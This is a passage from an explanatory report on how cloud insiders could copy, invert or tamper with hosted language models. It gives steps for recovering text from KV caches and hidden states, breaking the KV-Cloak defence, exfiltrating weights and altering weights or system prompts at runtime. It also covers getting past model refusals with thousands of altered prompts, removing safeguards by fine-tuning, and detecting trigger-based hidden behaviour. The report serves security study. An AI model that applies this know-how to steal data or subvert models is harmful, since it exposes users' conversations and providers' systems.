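The largest of these models had 94.6 million parameters and ran on a single consumer GPU. A model with 70 billion is about 740 times larger and would normally be split across several GPUs, which Oygenblik and colleagues did not try. Size alone may not be much of an obstacle, since the method's running time depended more on how the software arranged its records than on the number of weights. In one version of TensorFlow, a common framework, the 94.6-million-parameter model took slightly less time than one with 2.8 million. Unusual software could be a bigger problem, because the method assumes a standard, undisguised framework and a large developer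 may well have written its own.

### When the guest has its own GPU

On rented AI servers, the hypervisor commonly assigns a whole GPU to one guest, which then sends it commands and data directly. A snapshot of the guest's main memory does not include the GPU's memory, so Oygenblik and colleagues needed a second image to capture it. The host still sets up the connection and can take the GPU back.

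In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) include among their adversaries a privileged administrator who collects user data for training. The administrator does this by inspecting CPU memory, or by reading GPU memory through direct memory access, which lets devices move data without involving the processor. They designed a defence against this administrator but did not carry out these memory reads.

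*GPUBreach* (2026) does demonstrate a full dump of language model weights from GPU memory, which took about a minute and a half. The attacker was another customer sharing the same GPU, who gained read access to everything on the chip using Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. This confirms that anyone who gets past the GPU's access controls can read the weights. It provides little evidence about how easily a host could read a data-centre GPU that it has assigned to a guest, which neither Shi and colleagues nor Oygenblik and colleagues tested.

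An insider might not need to read the GPU directly. The weights pass through CPU memory on their way to the GPU, and the hypervisor can make a guest load them again by restarting it. A hypervisor that can write to the guest's memory can also alter the guest's software, which is allowed to read the GPU. Both routes follow from how the machines work, though a restart would show up in the customer's records.

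### How much there is to copy

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 2 bytes, take up 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits. Sending them over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 112 seconds. Rounding each weight to 4 bits would cut this to 35 GB and 28 seconds, but would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

The KV cache depends on the model's layout. Suppose the model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of cached vectors), and that each vector has 128 numbers of 2 bytes. Every token needs both a key and a value, so the cache takes

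2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token.

A conversation of 10,000 tokens then fills about 3.3 GB, while its English text, at about four characters per token, takes up about 40 KB.

| What the insider copies | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 140 GB | 112 seconds |
| KV cache for 10,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | 2.6 seconds |
| First layer of that cache | 41 MB | 0.03 seconds |
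| The text itself | About 40 KB | 0.00003 seconds |

The weights take up as much space as 3.5 million conversations of this length, so conversations are far easier to copy unnoticed. They are harder to capture, because each is in memory only briefly and an insider who wants many of them has to keep monitoring the memory. However, the customer can see little sign of monitoring from the hypervisor, and the conversations copied in a whole day might take up less space than one software update.

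### Limits on outgoing traffic

A developer that rents machines can send all outgoing traffic through a few gateways and cap the total rate. Anthropic uses limits of this kind to protect its weights. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, copying out 140 GB of weights would take 31 hours, which leaves plenty of time for an alarm to go off and someone to respond. A 40 KB conversation would take about 0.03 seconds. No workable cap could stop it, because the service exists to send out text, and stolen text looks much like an answer.

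Such a cap works against a thief inside the customer's account, whose traffic has to pass through the customer's gateways. But the cloud operator owns the underlying network, so it can send the hypervisor's copy out through the host's own connection or over its storage and maintenance networks, which the customer can't see or configure. Snapshots, migrations and backups already move large volumes of data there, so another 140 GB may not stand out. The weights might not even have to leave the building, since the operator has other GPUs there.

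An individual employee has less freedom than the operator, which may monitor its internal networks and limit what leaves them. Under those controls, the employee faces much the same problem as a thief in the customer's account, although 140 GB is small enough to carry out on a portable drive.

### Recovering text from a KV cache

Sometimes the insider can reach only the model's intermediate values, not the text itself. Providers often move KV caches, which hold some of these values, out of the GPU into a shared pool to save space and avoid repeating work. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) says that these caches are almost always transferred and stored in plaintext. Even a provider that runs the model in a TEE may keep the caches outside it for speed.

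Luo and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the cache and the model's weights, and tried three attacks on 1,000 real chats with seven models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The model computes each key and value by multiplying a token's vector by a weight matrix, so the simplest attack multiplies by the inverse matrix to recover the vector. This worked perfectly on the first layer of the older LLaMA 7B. It failed on Llama 3.1 8B, which, like most newer models, uses matrices that are not square and have no unique inverse.

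In their "collision" attack, the attacker guesses the tokens one at a time instead. The attacker runs a candidate token through its own copy of the model and measures the distance between the resulting cache entry and the stolen one. The distances for wrong tokens cluster together, and the distance for the right token is much smaller. The attacker then keeps that token and moves on to the next. Trying likely tokens first avoids most of the guesses. On a one-billion-parameter model, searching only the likeliest eighth of the vocabulary took 2.17 seconds on average and kept 96.1% of the accuracy.

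The results below are for the stronger version of this attack, in which the attacker first calibrates it by sending known prompts and looking at the caches they produce. An operator can do this by becoming a customer. The score measures similarity of meaning, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Target model | Attacker's copy | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
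| A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.894 | 0.258 | 0.762 |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaMA 7B | 0.075 | 0.062 | 0.060 |

Luo and colleagues call the attack on the fine-tuned model highly effective. That is hard to reconcile with the middle-layer result, but an attacker with the whole cache can choose the layer, and the attack works well on the first. The two models in the last row have very similar designs and differ mainly in having been trained separately, so the weights seem to be what matters, although Luo and colleagues describe the row as a mismatch of architectures.

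This gives only limited protection to a closed model, whose weights an outsider lacks. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the values cached in the first layer of the usual kind of model depend only on the token and a small part of the weights. That part is enough to build a dictionary that turns first-layer values back into tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and vectors of 8,192 numbers, it is mostly the table of token vectors, which takes up 128,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 2.1 GB, about 1.5% of the weights. An operator who can send text and see the cache could in principle fill in the dictionary by observation, without any weights.

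The third attack of Luo and colleagues requires no matching. The attacker loads the stolen cache into the model, adds an instruction to repeat the previous content, and lets the model answer. The average score was only 0.58, but that is enough to reveal the gist of many conversations. Shi and colleagues produced a related leak by exploiting a flaw in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, to make the server use the first user's cache for everyone. In their test, a user named Bob received a greeting meant for Alice.

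### A defence that lasted about a year

Luo and colleagues also proposed a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles each block of the cache before storing it. Yi and colleagues broke it in November 2026. For a block of cached values V, with one row per token, KV-Cloak stores

C = SP(VM + A).

M mixes the columns, S mixes the rows, and A adds a secret marker to one row. P then shuffles the rows in a new random order for each block. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible orders, which was supposed to make guessing impractical. S, M and the marker stay the same across requests.

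The attacker sends a prompt that repeats a single token. All the rows of V are then identical, so shuffling them changes nothing except the position of the marker, and the 21 trillion possibilities shrink to 16. Subtracting one stored block from another cancels the data and leaves

C<sub>i</sub> − C<sub>j</sub> = (s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>)aᵀ,

where a is the marker and s<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>j</sub> are columns of S. From such differences, and the known token, the attacker can work out everything needed to unscramble other people's blocks. If the marker lands at random, seeing all 16 positions takes 54 blocks on average, or fewer than 900 tokens. Luo and colleagues had themselves pointed out that identical tokens make shuffling invisible.

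In GPU runs with 3,000 real prompts and models of up to 32 billion parameters, Yi and colleagues recovered every token in every block. They did not recover the order of tokens within a block, so they used a language model to infer it. The reconstructed texts were close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.947 on a subset of 602 prompts. The missing order hardly affected their ability to identify secrets. In a test on 100 invented cases, their program picked the right password or card number from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

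The attack works only if KV-Cloak uses the same secrets for the attacker's prompt and the victim's, and Yi and colleagues did not measure how often that would happen in a real service. Changing the secrets regularly limits the damage. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the flaw. Yi and colleagues recommend ordinary authenticated encryption, which hides data and reveals any change to it. Luo and colleagues had rejected full encryption of the cache as too slow, but OpenAI says it already encrypts the prompt caches on its GPU machines.

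### Recovering text from hidden states

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at one layer and passes to the next. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models, two different prompts give different final states with probability one. Engineers had long assumed that hidden states lose information about the text, because many steps in the model can map different inputs to the same output.

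The proof treats the state as a smooth function of the model's weights. For any two prompts, the difference between their states is either zero for all weights or zero only for a vanishingly small set of weights. Finding one choice of weights for which the states differ rules out the first case. Random starting weights fall outside that small set, and ordinary training does not move them into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any model they tested.

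Their recovery method, SIPIT, works from left to right. A token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so once the earlier tokens are known, the current token is the only unknown. SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in an average of 112 and 549 seconds respectively. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the published code on 100 other prompts with GPT-2 and also recovered all of them, at 0.65 seconds per token.

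SIPIT needs the state at every position. The theorem implies that the last token's state alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient way to recover the prompt from that state.

Słowikowski and Majewski's own method was slower and reached 97.5% on ten-token prompts at its best setting. Most of its errors were in common words such as prepositions, and very few were in the words that carry the content. They also found that a wrong token leaves a large mismatch in the numbers, so an attacker can tell which recovered texts to trust without seeing the originals.

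Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tried much longer prompts. They recovered a 4,112-token medical question from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. The attack also worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. It did not recover any of the long prompts word for word. In one, it replaced "friend" with "boyfriend", an error that could matter a good deal in a private message but would not stop anyone from understanding it.

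Dong and colleagues recovered 53% of short prompts to Llama 2 7B exactly from the second layer, but only 4% from the last. Later results from SIPIT suggest that the drop came from their search method rather than from depth destroying the text. Dong and colleagues searched for the whole prompt at once, while SIPIT searches one token at a time and slows down only slightly in deeper layers. A fair comparison would need both methods to be run on the same model and prompts.

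An attacker without the weights can train a second model to translate states into text. Dong and colleagues scored 81.6 this way on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. The training text has to resemble what the victim writes, but a provider with many similar customers could probably arrange that.

Some newer models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a summary that the model updates with each token. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) extends this line of work to observers who get only a partial, noisy view of that state.

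### Recovering text from embeddings

Systems that search a company's documents for a model often store an embedding of each passage, a single list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. One list for a whole passage holds less information than one list per token, so the text can be recovered less completely. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 samples of each kind of text. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. They warn that these figures describe a single attack on particular datasets. Real systems usually embed much longer passages, which should be harder to recover exactly.

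*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the published methods and finds that all of them need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Access is easy to get if the model is a commercial one that anyone can pay to use.

### When an insider would need any of this

On an ordinary virtual machine, the prompt, its tokens and the answer are all in CPU memory, so anyone who can read that memory doesn't need to reconstruct them from a cache. Most document-search systems have to keep the original passages to give to the model, so those don't need to be reconstructed either.

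Inversion is useful when an attacker can reach the numbers but not the text. An employee who runs a storage pool for KV caches may have no access to the servers that handle prompts. A design may protect the CPU but leave the GPU exposed, as Talaria does. A provider may also delete the text of a conversation while keeping its cache. This can happen at OpenAI even under zero data retention, so the promise of zero retention depends on the cache's encryption for as long as the cache lasts.

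Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that any company storing hidden states is in effect storing the user's words and should have the same legal duties as one that stores the text itself. This seems right for states kept at every position, since the text can be recovered from them so well. It is less clear for a single embedding, from which half or more of the short texts were not recovered exactly.

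### Whether cloud staff have this access

None of these experiments took place inside a large commercial cloud. The researchers used their own machines, or assumed that the attacker already had the memory image, the cache or the hidden states. Yi and colleagues state that an attacker must already have access to the cache to carry out their attack. The results therefore show what someone who controls the hypervisor could gain, but not how many people have that control.

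A hypervisor can read a guest's memory, but the staff who maintain it can't necessarily do so. An operator can remove the commands for reading guest memory, forbid logins to the host, or require a second person's approval. Assessing how well these limits work requires audits, because laboratory experiments can't settle the question.

There may also be ways around them, possibly through the server's management controller, which lies below the hypervisor. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 flaws in controller software common across the industry and wrote nine working exploits. With full control of the controller, they changed how the server started up and got command-line access to its main operating system without a password. Secure Boot, which checks software at start-up, was off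 on that machine, but they showed that they could also turn it off through the controller.

On a cloud server, the hypervisor usually runs in the main operating system, so someone with access only to the management network might reach the guests' memory without being given rights to the hypervisor. NVIDIA did not go as far as accessing guest memory. Changes to the start-up settings take effect only when the server restarts, which wipes the memory of running guests, so the intruder would have to wait for the next customer's model to load. The software's maker has since received the details and patched the flaws, but each operator still has to install the patches.

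## What copied weights reveal

A model's copied weights are a set of large arrays of numbers, and the sizes of these arrays reveal most of the architecture without any analysis. For example, a table with 128,000 rows and 8,192 columns means a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and vectors of 8,192 numbers. A pattern of arrays that repeats 80 times means 80 layers. If 70 billion numbers fill 140 GB, the numerical format uses 2 bytes per weight. The sizes leave a few details ambiguous. A key matrix 1,024 columns wide could serve 8 heads of 128 numbers or 16 heads of 64, but the configuration file that normally sits beside the weights specifies which. Developers of closed models usually keep these facts secret, so a rival would learn something from the list of files alone.

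A thief who copies the weights can use the model's abilities just by running it. The thief would have to analyze the model to learn what text the developer trained it on or what a later round of training was for, and such analysis has mixed results.

### Running the copy

To run the copied weights, the thief needs enough GPUs and software that matches the architecture, but doesn't need to understand the weights. The copy can do whatever the original model can. The thief could sell access to it, build it into products or train another model on its answers. The copy does not improve, so its value falls as the developer releases better models.

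The developer's filters, abuse logs and account bans stay on the provider's servers when the weights are copied. Safeguards trained into the model are copied with the weights, but whoever holds the weights can weaken those safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples). *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a fairly mild case, in which fine-tuning made GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models recite much more of copyrighted books. For the novel *Gone Girl*, one measure of recall rose from 6.2 to about 35 in all three. GPT and Gemini are closed, so their fine-tuning presumably ran on the vendors' own services. A vendor can inspect the examples and refuse the job there, whereas a thief can fine-tune copied weights without that check.

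An attacker can also use a private copy to practise attacks on the original service. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four closed models to continue copyrighted books. Two refused until the researchers had sent many randomly altered versions of the request, in one case thousands. A provider could notice thousands of near-identical requests from one account, but would not see the same attempts on a stolen copy.

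### How well open models stand in for stolen ones

Researchers cannot easily experiment on a stolen frontier model, so they use open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. The same tools work on downloaded and stolen weights, but the models may differ in size, training data and how hard their developers worked to limit memorisation.

Researchers have partly checked whether open models can stand in for closed ones in studies of memorised text. Ahmed and colleagues extracted text from copyrighted books from all four closed models they tested, including almost all of two books from one model. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books, recovered 10% or less. Closed models clearly memorise books too, but these tests can't measure how much text the weights hold, because they used the public interface with the safeguards on. The models also date from 2025. The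 experiments described below on training data and fine-tuning haven't been checked against closed models. They used models of at most 32 billion parameters, and many used far smaller ones.

### Recovering memorised text

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of 200 particular books 14 open models had memorised. Their method works through a book as follows:

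1. Take a passage of 100 tokens and split it into two halves of 50.
2. Run the model over the passage once. For each token in the second half, record the probability the model gave it after seeing everything before it. Tokens outside the 40 likeliest at that point count as zero.
3. Multiply the 50 probabilities together. The product, p, is the chance that the model would write the second half word for word if prompted with the first.
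4. Count the passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%.
5. Move ten characters along and repeat to the end of the book.

For *The Great Gatsby* this means about 27,000 overlapping passages. The 0.1% threshold is stricter than it looks, because a model that gave every token a probability of 87.1% would only just reach it (0.871<sup>50</sup> is about 0.001). The researchers calculated coverage, the share of a book's characters that fall in the second half of at least one extracted passage. The table gives coverage at two higher thresholds for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel.

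| Model | Book | Coverage, p at least 1% | Coverage, p at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. Llama 3.1 70B reached the 0.1% threshold on average for only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contains those books, but it had memorised a few books almost completely. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", the researchers got this model to write out nearly all of *Harry Potter*, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. To get it past the ends of chapters, they inserted the next chapter heading.

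They also tested books that the models could not have memorised. In a novel published after Llama 3.1's training, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations scored less than a trillionth of the threshold. The high scores are therefore not lucky guesses.

These results are of limited use to a thief because the method scores text that the tester already has. It suits an author who wants to prove that a model contains a book, but a thief looking for unknown secrets has to let the model generate text and then work out which parts it memorized and which it made up. Cooper and colleagues point out that a passage at the 0.1% threshold takes about 1,000 attempts to produce, with nothing to show which attempt is correct.

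### Telling memory from good guessing

A capable model can also complete a sentence it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, dealt with this by scoring similar texts from after the model's training alongside the texts under suspicion. If N of these control texts give k scores at least as high as the suspected text, then

p-value = (k + 1) / (N + 1).

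If none of 999 control texts scores as high as the suspected text, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, and chance is a poor explanation for the score. The calculation requires controls that resemble the suspected text in source, format and length.

The model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia articles in its training data. It did so for about 1.8% of newer articles, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was probably just predictable text. Guessing is much harder for 50-token passages from books, and the probability threshold for counting such a passage as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B was as low as 10<sup>−27</sup>. A passage can pass that threshold and still be far too unlikely for anyone to produce by sampling. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore call text "extractable" only if the model has memorised it and will almost certainly produce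 it within a realistic number of attempts, so failing to extract a text does not show that it is absent from the weights.

A thief who has the weights can see every probability the model computes, which a chat service normally does not show. For example, a thief who already has a leaked contract might be able to use these probabilities to confirm that the developer trained on it, but would find it much harder to reconstruct a contract without any of its text.

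### Inferring the training data

Sometimes a thief has two sets of weights, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the difference between them to look for the fine-tuning data. Training on any document moves the weights in some direction. If g(x) is the direction for document x, θ<sub>0</sub> the original weights and θ<sub>f</sub> the final ones, the method searches a public collection for the set of documents that makes

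Σ g(x) · (θ<sub>f</sub> − θ<sub>0</sub>)

as large as possible. In other words, it looks for documents that would together have pushed the model the way it actually went. It adds them one at a time, because the documents with the best individual scores tend to be nearly identical.

The researchers tested this on small text classifiers by training new models on 1,000 chosen documents and comparing them with models trained on random documents or on the real data:

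| Task | Random documents | Chosen documents | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia categories (DBPedia) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The chosen documents were useful substitutes for the originals but hardly more similar to them than the random ones. For AG News, a measure of distance from the real data fell only from 1.11 to 1.07. In a separate check, replacing all the chosen documents with real ones reduced it to 0.685. An attacker could find the actual training documents this way only if they were already in the public collection.

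The method also needs the earlier weights, which a server running a finished frontier model doesn't need to store. Fine-tunes made for individual customers are more exposed. Many are adapters, most commonly LoRA, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a base model's behavior without changing its own weights. The server needs both the base model and the adapter to answer the customer's requests, so an insider who can copy one can probably copy the other.

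### Traces of a fine-tuning subject

Comparing the two models' hidden states can reveal more than comparing their weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. They subtracted one model's hidden states from the other's at the middle layer, for the first five tokens only, and averaged the differences. They then identified the words these averages most resembled, and also added amplified versions of the averages to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while it wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the averages resembled words such as "Culinary", and the model with the averages added began something like a cake recipe when asked for a joke, even though the web text had nothing to do with baking.

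To measure how much this reveals, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent and asked it what the fine-tuning was for. It identified the broad purpose of 91% of 33 fine-tuned models after at most five exchanges with each pair of models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

The traces seem to have been so strong because all 33 models were trained narrowly, mostly on a single subject. The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data made the agent fail on average. A developer could hide a fine-tune's subject this way, but in some tests the mixing also made the model learn its intended lesson less well.

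Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, tested whether a classifier could identify an adapter's subject after training on other datasets in the same field but not the adapter's own. The test used 36 adapters for one small base model and covered five fields, including medicine and code, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 42% of the time using statistics of the adapter's weights, 61% using hidden states, and 64% using written answers to neutral prompts such as "Describe your morning routine". The weights result is uncertain enough to be consistent with guessing. In this test, a customer who could chat with the fine-tuned model would have learned at least as much about its subject as a thief with the file. Rane suspects that the chosen statistics discard useful information, so better tools might change this.

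Adapters were much easier to match to a known dataset. The classifier always identified which of 18 datasets an adapter was trained on from its weights alone, including when the adapter was trained on a fresh sample of the same data. A thief with a copy of a suspected dataset could train an adapter on it and compare it with the stolen one. However, Rane trained every adapter with nearly the same settings, while a thief would have to guess the victim's settings.

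### Whether weights contain users' conversations

Answering a question does not change a model's weights, and the server keeps the conversation separately. If a developer has never trained on its users' chats, someone who steals the weights gets none of those chats.

If the developer did train on chats, some may be recoverable. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted dialogues in the training text of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Each dialogue reflected an invented personality and had a random username, and some appeared up to 256 times. The models memorised repeated chats, but personal facts were hard to extract. Given a username and ten personalities, the models picked the right personality about as often as chance. Given a personality and ten usernames, they picked the right username at best 34% of the time, for chats that appeared 64 times. The researchers describe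 such figures as lower bounds, since a better attack might find more.

Most real conversations appear once, not 64 times. Wei and colleagues also found that a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the same planted text less strongly than one trained on 100 billion. Commercial models train on far more, such as 15 trillion for Llama 3. When the planted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten it by the end. An ordinary chat in a large model's main training data is therefore probably hard to recover, unless people have copied it widely.

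The weights can also hold only a limited amount of text. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of 3.95 bits per parameter when training changes the whole model. If the same rate applied to 70 billion parameters, the weights could store about 35 GB. That is enough for some 860,000 of the 40 KB conversations in the earlier example, or several times as many if the model compresses them well. But the weights also have to store everything else the model has learned, so a popular service's full chat history would not fit.

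### Customer fine-tunes and adapters

The risk is greatest when a company fine-tunes a model on its own records. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* lists clinical notes, customer conversations and private code among the data that companies often use. The sensitive text then makes up a large part of a small dataset and comes at the end of training, so other data does not dilute it and later training does not make the model forget it. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines how models also memorise personal details that appear only in their inputs and are irrelevant to the task. For example, a support bot trained to sort complaints into categories could retain the customers' names.

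Adapters may leak less than full fine-tunes. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA greatly reduced memorisation in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models, with almost no copied text in their outputs. However, a test for copied text can miss other leaks. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites an attack on LoRA adapters that tests whether a particular text was in the training data. Using the base model for comparison, the attack scored about 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An insider might use it to check whether a particular patient's letter was in a hospital's training set, but would need to have the letter already.

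Someone who holds the weights can also train the model to reveal information it no longer gives when asked. In *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers taught small models people's email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron, then trained them on Wikipedia text until they gave fewer correct addresses. To recover the addresses, an attacker prompts the model to guess them and trains an adapter on the guesses the model rates as most likely, without an outside source of real addresses. Across six models with up to 4 billion parameters, the share of target addresses recovered rose by 6 to 21 percentage points.

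The attack worked even when none of the names used to train the adapter were targets. To check that the adapter had not simply learned how Enron addresses are built, Li and colleagues put the same adapters on a matched model that had not been trained on the targets. The adapters gave no improvement there, but they raised the result from 42% to 63% on the model that had been trained on the targets. The attack did much worse on random pairings, where the name gives no clue to the answer, so it threatens email addresses more than passwords or card numbers.

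A company that fine-tunes a model on its support chats should probably guard the resulting weights about as carefully as the chats themselves. Much of this evidence comes from small models, and the attacks recover only part of the training data, but the company cannot reliably tell which part.

### Reading hidden behaviour from weights

It would be useful to open a file of weights and see what a model tends to do, such as flatter its users or misbehave when it receives a secret phrase. Takehi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small neural networks and asked what the networks were for. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, adding untrained networks as controls and fixing the grading rules in advance.

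Claude recognised all ten untrained networks. It named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts, and in small language models it found the parts that copy earlier text in all 15 attempts. Claude could often recognise a mechanism, but when asked about training data it tended to name whatever such networks usually train on. It said "English" in all 15 attempts, although only one of the three language models had trained on English. The others had trained on computer code and on Japanese in Latin letters. For networks that draw circles, squares or triangles, it answered "handwritten digits", a standard practice dataset, in 11 of 21 attempts. A person reading Claude's answers without knowing the truth could not tell the analysis from the guesses.

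The two studies also had opposite results on the test closest to detecting hidden behaviour, in which an AI system had to identify which of two small language models had been trained to flatter. From the weights alone, GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts and Claude succeeded in all six. Kundu gave Claude the model's vocabulary and the table of token vectors, which may have helped. Both AI systems also knew what behaviour to look for and that one of the two models had it. Someone who has stolen a single model, or is checking one for sabotage, has neither advantage.

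Size adds to the difficulty. Kundu found that each weight takes up at least 2.6 tokens when written out as text, so a 70-billion-parameter model would fill more than 180 billion tokens. An AI system can instead analyse the weights with code, as Claude did for the larger networks, but the flattery test used a model with only 270 million parameters.

Running the model and watching its hidden states helps. GPT-6 Astra identified the flattering model in all three pairs once it could see which earlier words each model attended to. But this method covers only the prompts that someone thought to try, so a tester who never enters a secret phrase may miss a behaviour that depends on it. Minder and colleagues also warn that success on narrowly fine-tuned test models is a poor guide to other models, because narrow fine-tuning leaves much stronger traces than ordinary chat training.

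## Altering answers and tool results

A hypervisor that can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory can usually write to it too, so an insider who controls the hypervisor can change what the user gets back. Copying weights or reading conversations, by contrast, leaves the service working as before. Tampering can do more harm with agents, which are models that act through outside programs, because one changed line can lead to a payment or a deleted file.

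### Six places to interfere

| Place | What the operator changes | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | Some of the learned numbers | Every answer, or only those on a chosen subject |
| System prompt | The provider's instructions, which come before the user's text | Every conversation that uses the prompt |
| Tokenizer | The table that turns token numbers into text | Every answer that contains a chosen token |
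| Sampled output | The choice among likely tokens, or the finished text | Single answers |
| Tool output | Text from an outside program, before it reaches the model | Single tasks |
| The whole model | A cheaper model runs in place of the one the customer pays for | All requests, or a selection |

The system prompt is probably the easiest to change. It is plain text in CPU memory, users rarely see it, and one extra sentence telling the model to favour a certain supplier would affect every conversation.

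Interference with sampling is harder to notice because the operator can pick an answer the model might have given anyway. At each step the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the provider's software draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model would normally answer a question "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, an operator who controls the draw can make it answer "no" every time.

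Swapping in a smaller model mainly saves money. The computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so a provider that charges for a 70-billion-parameter model but runs one with 8 billion does about 11% of the computation. This gives inference providers an incentive to swap models, including a cloud company that is also the inference provider, as AWS is on Bedrock. A cloud operator that only rents out machines gains nothing from the swap, because its customer pays for the machine whichever model runs on it.

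In the experiments below, the researchers played intruders, other customers or dishonest suppliers, not cloud operators. Most of these attackers must first gain the access that some of the operator's staff already have.

### Weights changed while the model runs

A developer can sign the weight files, and the server can check the signature as it loads them, but this doesn't protect against later changes to the copy in memory. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes a report by the security firm Eclypsium that calls this an "integrity gap" between the weights the server loaded and the weights now producing answers.

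Working with NVIDIA, Eclypsium demonstrated such an attack on an NVIDIA platform in October 2026, according to *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). The attacker must control the server's management controller or its data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor that handles network and storage traffic. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) adds that certain protections must be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

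The researchers remotely changed a model's weights, which raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second scenario, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), such attacks take less than a minute and users notice nothing. Users could plausibly miss the change to the forecast, because they have no correct figure to compare it with.

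NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The reply is consistent with the experiment, which needed the protections to be off. An outside hacker would have to reach the DPU and find the protections off, which are two serious obstacles. They may not be obstacles for a cloud operator, whose staff manage these chips and choose many of their settings. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible. Still, two chosen questions don't show how the altered models performed on everything else, which would determine how soon a customer noticed.

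Eclypsium sells protection for this kind of hardware, so it benefits if the threat looks serious. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes its report's warning that a subtle change could bias a model towards unsafe software components or weaker checks on security certificates. This example is less dramatic than the report's other one, but it may be more worrying because a company might ship the resulting code long before anyone traced the flaw to the model.

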